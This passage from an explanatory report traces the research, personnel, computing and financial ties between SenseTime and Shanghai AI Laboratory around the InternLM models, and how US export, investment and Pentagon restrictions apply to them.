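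A planned split, with the laboratory doing research and SenseTime handling the commercial side, explains the later events less well. The laboratory could have specialised in research without removing SenseTime's name, and the InternLM2 report had credited both while the laboratory managed the licences. SenseTime would not have needed to publish its own research series under such a split. Both organisations now develop open models for text and images, and SenseTime compares its models with the laboratory's.

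A gradual separation explains these facts, and SenseTime seems to have moved first. In its annual report for 2023, written before SenseNova 5.0 came out in April 2024, SenseTime had already shifted the GPT-3.5-turbo claim to SenseNova. At about the same time, the InternLM2 report still listed SenseTime as a partner.

This reading depends mostly on missing names, which is its weakness. Neither side appears to have announced a break, and SenseTime could still be supplying engineers or computing power without credit. Most plausibly, the partners divided the work in 2023 and were developing separate model families by early 2025.

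## How is SenseTime tied to state-backed research institutes?

The strongest tie between SenseTime and Shanghai AI Laboratory was Tang Xiao'ou, who both controlled the company and directed the laboratory until his death in December 2023. Other researchers also had links to both organisations, which built software together. Much less is known about any financial ties between them.

### Tang and his colleagues

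When Tang died on 15 December 2023, aged 55, he was director of both the laboratory and Pujiang Lab, according to SenseTime's obituary (2023). The two institutes were probably closely related, since the laboratory's other name, PJLab, seems to stand for Pujiang Lab. Shanghai Municipal Government's *SenseTime founder Tang Xiao'ou passes away* (2023) credits him with helping to found the city's AI laboratories.

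He had been an executive director of SenseTime since 2021. Zhang (2023), in *SenseTime Sinks After Chinese AI Startup's Co-Founder, Biggest Shareholder Dies*, puts his stake at 20.6%, the largest of any shareholder and almost twice Alibaba's 10.8%. His share of the votes was much larger, because he held Class A shares, which carry extra votes. Hong Kong's listing rules allow up to ten votes for each such share. At ten votes, Tang's stake gave him almost three quarters of the total:

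(20.6 × 10) ÷ (20.6 × 10 + 79.4) ≈ 72%

The true figure would be slightly lower if other founders also held Class A shares. Even so, the head of a state-backed laboratory controlled the company that was the laboratory's equal partner on the first InternLM model.

That link ended with his death. His shares lost their extra votes, Zhang reports. By July 2024 the laboratory had a new director, Zhou Bowen, a professor at Tsinghua University. SenseTime's name disappeared from InternLM's credits within about a year of the death, so the death may have contributed to the separation, but neither organisation appears to have said so.

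Wang Xiaogang and Lin Dahua were among SenseTime's founders, according to CUHK's newsletter. Lin and Qiao Yu were both senior authors on the InternLM2 report.

| Person | SenseTime | The laboratory | Universities and academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Xiao'ou | Founder; executive director, 2021–2023 | Director until December 2023 | CUHK from 1998 |
| Lin Dahua | Co-founder; executive director by the 2024 annual report | Leading scientist in January 2024 | CUHK; in 2024, director of its Interdisciplinary Institute of Artificial Intelligence |
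| Wang Xiaogang | Co-founder and chief scientist; executive director in the 2021, 2023 and 2025 annual reports | None known | CUHK from 2009 |
| Qiao Yu | None known | Leading scientist | Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |

Lin is the clearest link after Tang, but his posts may not have overlapped for long. He spoke for the laboratory in January 2024 and joined SenseTime's board later, since the company's 2023 annual report did not list him as a director. It is unclear whether he kept his laboratory post after that. He was still an executive director of SenseTime in its 2025 report.

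Another SenseTime director, Xue Lan, is a professor at Tsinghua, a state university, and has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance. He has been on the board since at least the company's first annual report. But he is an independent director, whose job is to oversee the company, so his seat is weak evidence of joint research.

### Money

SenseTime has sold services to public universities. Its 2023 annual report lists Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong among its generative AI customers but does not give the amount either paid. Xinhua Hospital, which belongs to Shanghai Jiao Tong's medical school, used the company's medical chatbot.

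City governments used to be a far bigger source of income for SenseTime. At the end of 2021, 140 cities were using SenseFoundry, its system for helping officials manage traffic, emergencies and other city business. The Smart City division earned 2.14 billion yuan that year, about 46% of revenue, according to SenseTime's *Annual Report 2021*. By 2023 the division's share had fallen below 10%. This income made SenseTime dependent on the state as a customer, but the cities were paying for products, not joint research.

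It is unclear whether the laboratory paid SenseTime for computing power, whether SenseTime helped fund the laboratory, or how much public grant money supported their joint work. Any payments between the two before December 2023 would have involved a conflict of interest, because Tang led the laboratory and held most of SenseTime's votes.

### Computing power and official roles

SenseTime's largest computing site at the time was in Lingang, a Shanghai development zone that the city government promotes. It opened in January 2022 with a planned peak of 3.74 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second). SenseTime's 23 existing clusters totalled 1.17 exaflops, so the new centre would more than quadruple the company's capacity. By the end of 2023, SenseTime had further sites in cities such as Shenzhen and Chongqing and was running 45,000 GPUs with a total of 12 exaflops.

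Authorities and companies in Lingang treated SenseTime as a leader. SenseTime (2023) reported that a conference there recognised it as the head of the area's computing industry on 2 June 2023, five days before the partners announced InternLM. Participants also launched the Lingang New Area Intelligent Computing Alliance. The company's announcement doesn't list the alliance's members or their obligations, so the alliance is not evidence that SenseTime and the laboratory shared machines.

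FengWu is better evidence of a tie. The laboratory led the development of this AI model, which was released in April 2023 and forecasts the weather more than ten days ahead. In the same announcement, SenseTime wrote that SenseCore had "played a crucial role" in the work, though it did not mention the laboratory. SenseTime's infrastructure therefore supported at least one of the laboratory's major projects shortly before InternLM appeared. The company does not say whether it donated the capacity, rented it out or contributed it as a partner. SenseCore had more than 40 core clients at the time, some of them academic.

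In September 2018 the Ministry of Science and Technology also chose SenseTime to run the national open innovation platform for computer vision. Companies given this role are supposed to share tools and resources with other developers in their field. The ministry had already given Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech company iFlytek the same role in other fields, so it marks SenseTime as a favoured company but does not tie it to the laboratory in particular.

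### Joint laboratories and shared software

SenseTime's oldest research tie is to CUHK's Multimedia Laboratory, or MMLab, which Tang set up in 2001. In 2014 his team there developed what CUHK describes as the first face-recognition algorithm to outperform people, and he founded SenseTime the same year. Lin told the newsletter that Tang wanted a company because research could not show its full value inside a university laboratory. Wang and Lin had both been Tang's students.

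In 2020 the university and SenseTime jointly set up the Centre for Perceptual and Interactive Intelligence (CPII) under InnoHK, a Hong Kong government programme that funds research centres. This is one of SenseTime's best-documented ties to a publicly funded institute. CPII's *In Honor of the Life and Legacy of Professor Xiaoou Tang* calls SenseTime "a close partner" and lists computer vision, smart cities and health as areas of joint work. The work produced patents as well as papers, but the tribute does not name the patents' owners, so it does not show how far SenseTime profited from the public money.

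SenseTime also had separate joint laboratories with CUHK and the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology. Researchers from both worked on ESRGAN, a 2018 program for sharpening images. Tang and Qiao co-wrote its paper with others, so Qiao was working with SenseTime's founder two years before the Shanghai laboratory existed. His connection to the company seems to have come through this joint research rather than a job there.

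Much of the shared work was free software. OpenMMLab, a collection of computer vision tools, had more than a million downloads by the end of 2021 and users in 110 countries and regions. SenseTime presents OpenMMLab as its own platform, while CUHK describes it as a project that Lin leads.

In its 2021 report, SenseTime wrote that it had released OpenDILab, a set of tools for training AI to make decisions, jointly with the laboratory and other institutions. Two years later, it listed OpenDILab among the libraries "launched by SenseTime" and left out the laboratory, as it did with InternLM.

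SenseTime introduced the self-driving system UniAD as its own at the Lingang conference, but researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wuhan University co-wrote the paper on it.

DeepLink may be the most strategically important of these projects. It lets developers run standard AI programs on Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Most AI software relies on CUDA, a platform that works only with chips from the American company Nvidia. DeepLink replaces CUDA with more than 300 basic operations, which SenseTime claims cover 99.5% of what large models need from it. SenseTime says it "co-developed" the software but doesn't name a partner, though DeepLink is a project of the laboratory. The state-backed laboratory was thus helping SenseTime depend less on American hardware, which US export controls had made difficult to buy.

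### What the US restrictions forbid

Three US government departments have each restricted dealings with SenseTime in a different way. A separate list of research institutes includes two universities that worked on InternLM.

| List | Named | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce Department) | SenseTime's Beijing subsidiary, October 2019 | Supplying it with goods, software or technology under US export rules without a licence |
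| Chinese military-industrial companies (Treasury) | SenseTime Group Limited, December 2021 | Americans buying or selling its publicly traded shares |
| Chinese military companies (Pentagon) | SenseTime Group, in the June 2026 edition | Pentagon contracts with the company |
| Section 1286 list (Pentagon) | Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, July 2026 | Pentagon-funded basic research with listed institutions |

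The Commerce Department and the Treasury acted over surveillance in Xinjiang, long before InternLM existed. The Treasury's decision came during SenseTime's stock market listing, which the company postponed and completed later that month. Silverado, a Washington think tank, groups the Entity List with measures for foreign policy goals such as fighting forced labour, and the two company lists with measures aimed at China's military.

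The Entity List has the most practical effect on a research partnership, because its restrictions still apply to goods after they leave the United States. Even a Chinese institute would need a US licence to pass controlled American chips on to the listed subsidiary, though not just to do research with SenseTime.

The Pentagon's list of military companies is less severe because it brings no immediate sanctions. However, a ban on direct Pentagon contracts took effect in June 2026, and a ban on indirect purchases follows a year later, according to Stan (2026), in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. The June update added dozens of companies, and Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) describes it as part of a steady expansion.

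In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Pentagon gives two reasons for listing SenseTime. It cites an indirect affiliation with the commission that manages China's state-owned companies and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It gives the same reasons for Alibaba and Baidu, but says that Yitu, another Chinese face-recognition company, has an indirect affiliation with the army. The SenseTime entry does not mention Shanghai AI Laboratory or any joint research, so the partnership does not seem to have been a reason for the listing.

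Neither the laboratory nor CUHK is on the Pentagon's list of military companies or the research list that the Pentagon published in July 2026. The research list names 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China. It includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and ten of its affiliates, but not the Shenzhen institutes where Qiao worked.

Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong are new to the research list. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* explains that the Pentagon can no longer fund basic research that involves working with a listed institution or using its equipment. It also warns researchers that working with someone affiliated with a listed institution could hurt their chances of federal funding. An American team with Pentagon money therefore could not develop a successor to InternLM2 with Fudan. The department's explanation of the funding ban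 mentions only collaboration and equipment, not downloading published weights.

The laboratory's status on the Entity List is less certain, because the Commerce Department amends that list several times a year. It has already added two comparable institutes, starting with Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Under the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), suppliers need a licence to send Peng Cheng anything covered by US export rules, and the department will normally refuse. Later that year the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which called the decision a "mistake" and demanded its reversal, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. State backing did not keep either institute off the list, and a similar listing would make it much harder for the Shanghai laboratory to buy American equipment legally.

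### The dispute over civilian research

The Pentagon argues that listed institutions raise the risk of others misusing research paid for by American taxpayers. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said the update would protect "the integrity of the American scientific enterprise", according to the Department of War. But the department did not publish its evidence against individual institutions (Frontado, 2026, *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities*).

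Kharon, a company that supplies data for sanctions checks, reports that a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong took part in research on hypersonic weapons, and that at least five of the university's schools hold licences for military work. Fudan's school of microelectronics lists "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users, among its guiding goals. Richard Fisher of the International Assessment and Strategy Center told Kharon that although neither university is a military academy, both produce research and talent that can help modernise the army.

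This is a serious argument about the two universities, but it has little bearing on InternLM. Kharon's examples come from materials science and chip design, and none involves SenseTime or a language model. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that the Pentagon's two lists are a way to "name and shame" and carry narrower obligations than the Entity List.

China's Commerce Ministry replied that the US was "politicizing, weaponizing and instrumentalizing scientific cooperation". In the state-run China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), experts warned that the new limits could also harm American research. "Scientific cooperation" fairly describes the open InternLM models, but it fits the private 104B and 123B models less well because SenseTime was already under US sanctions when it put them to commercial use.
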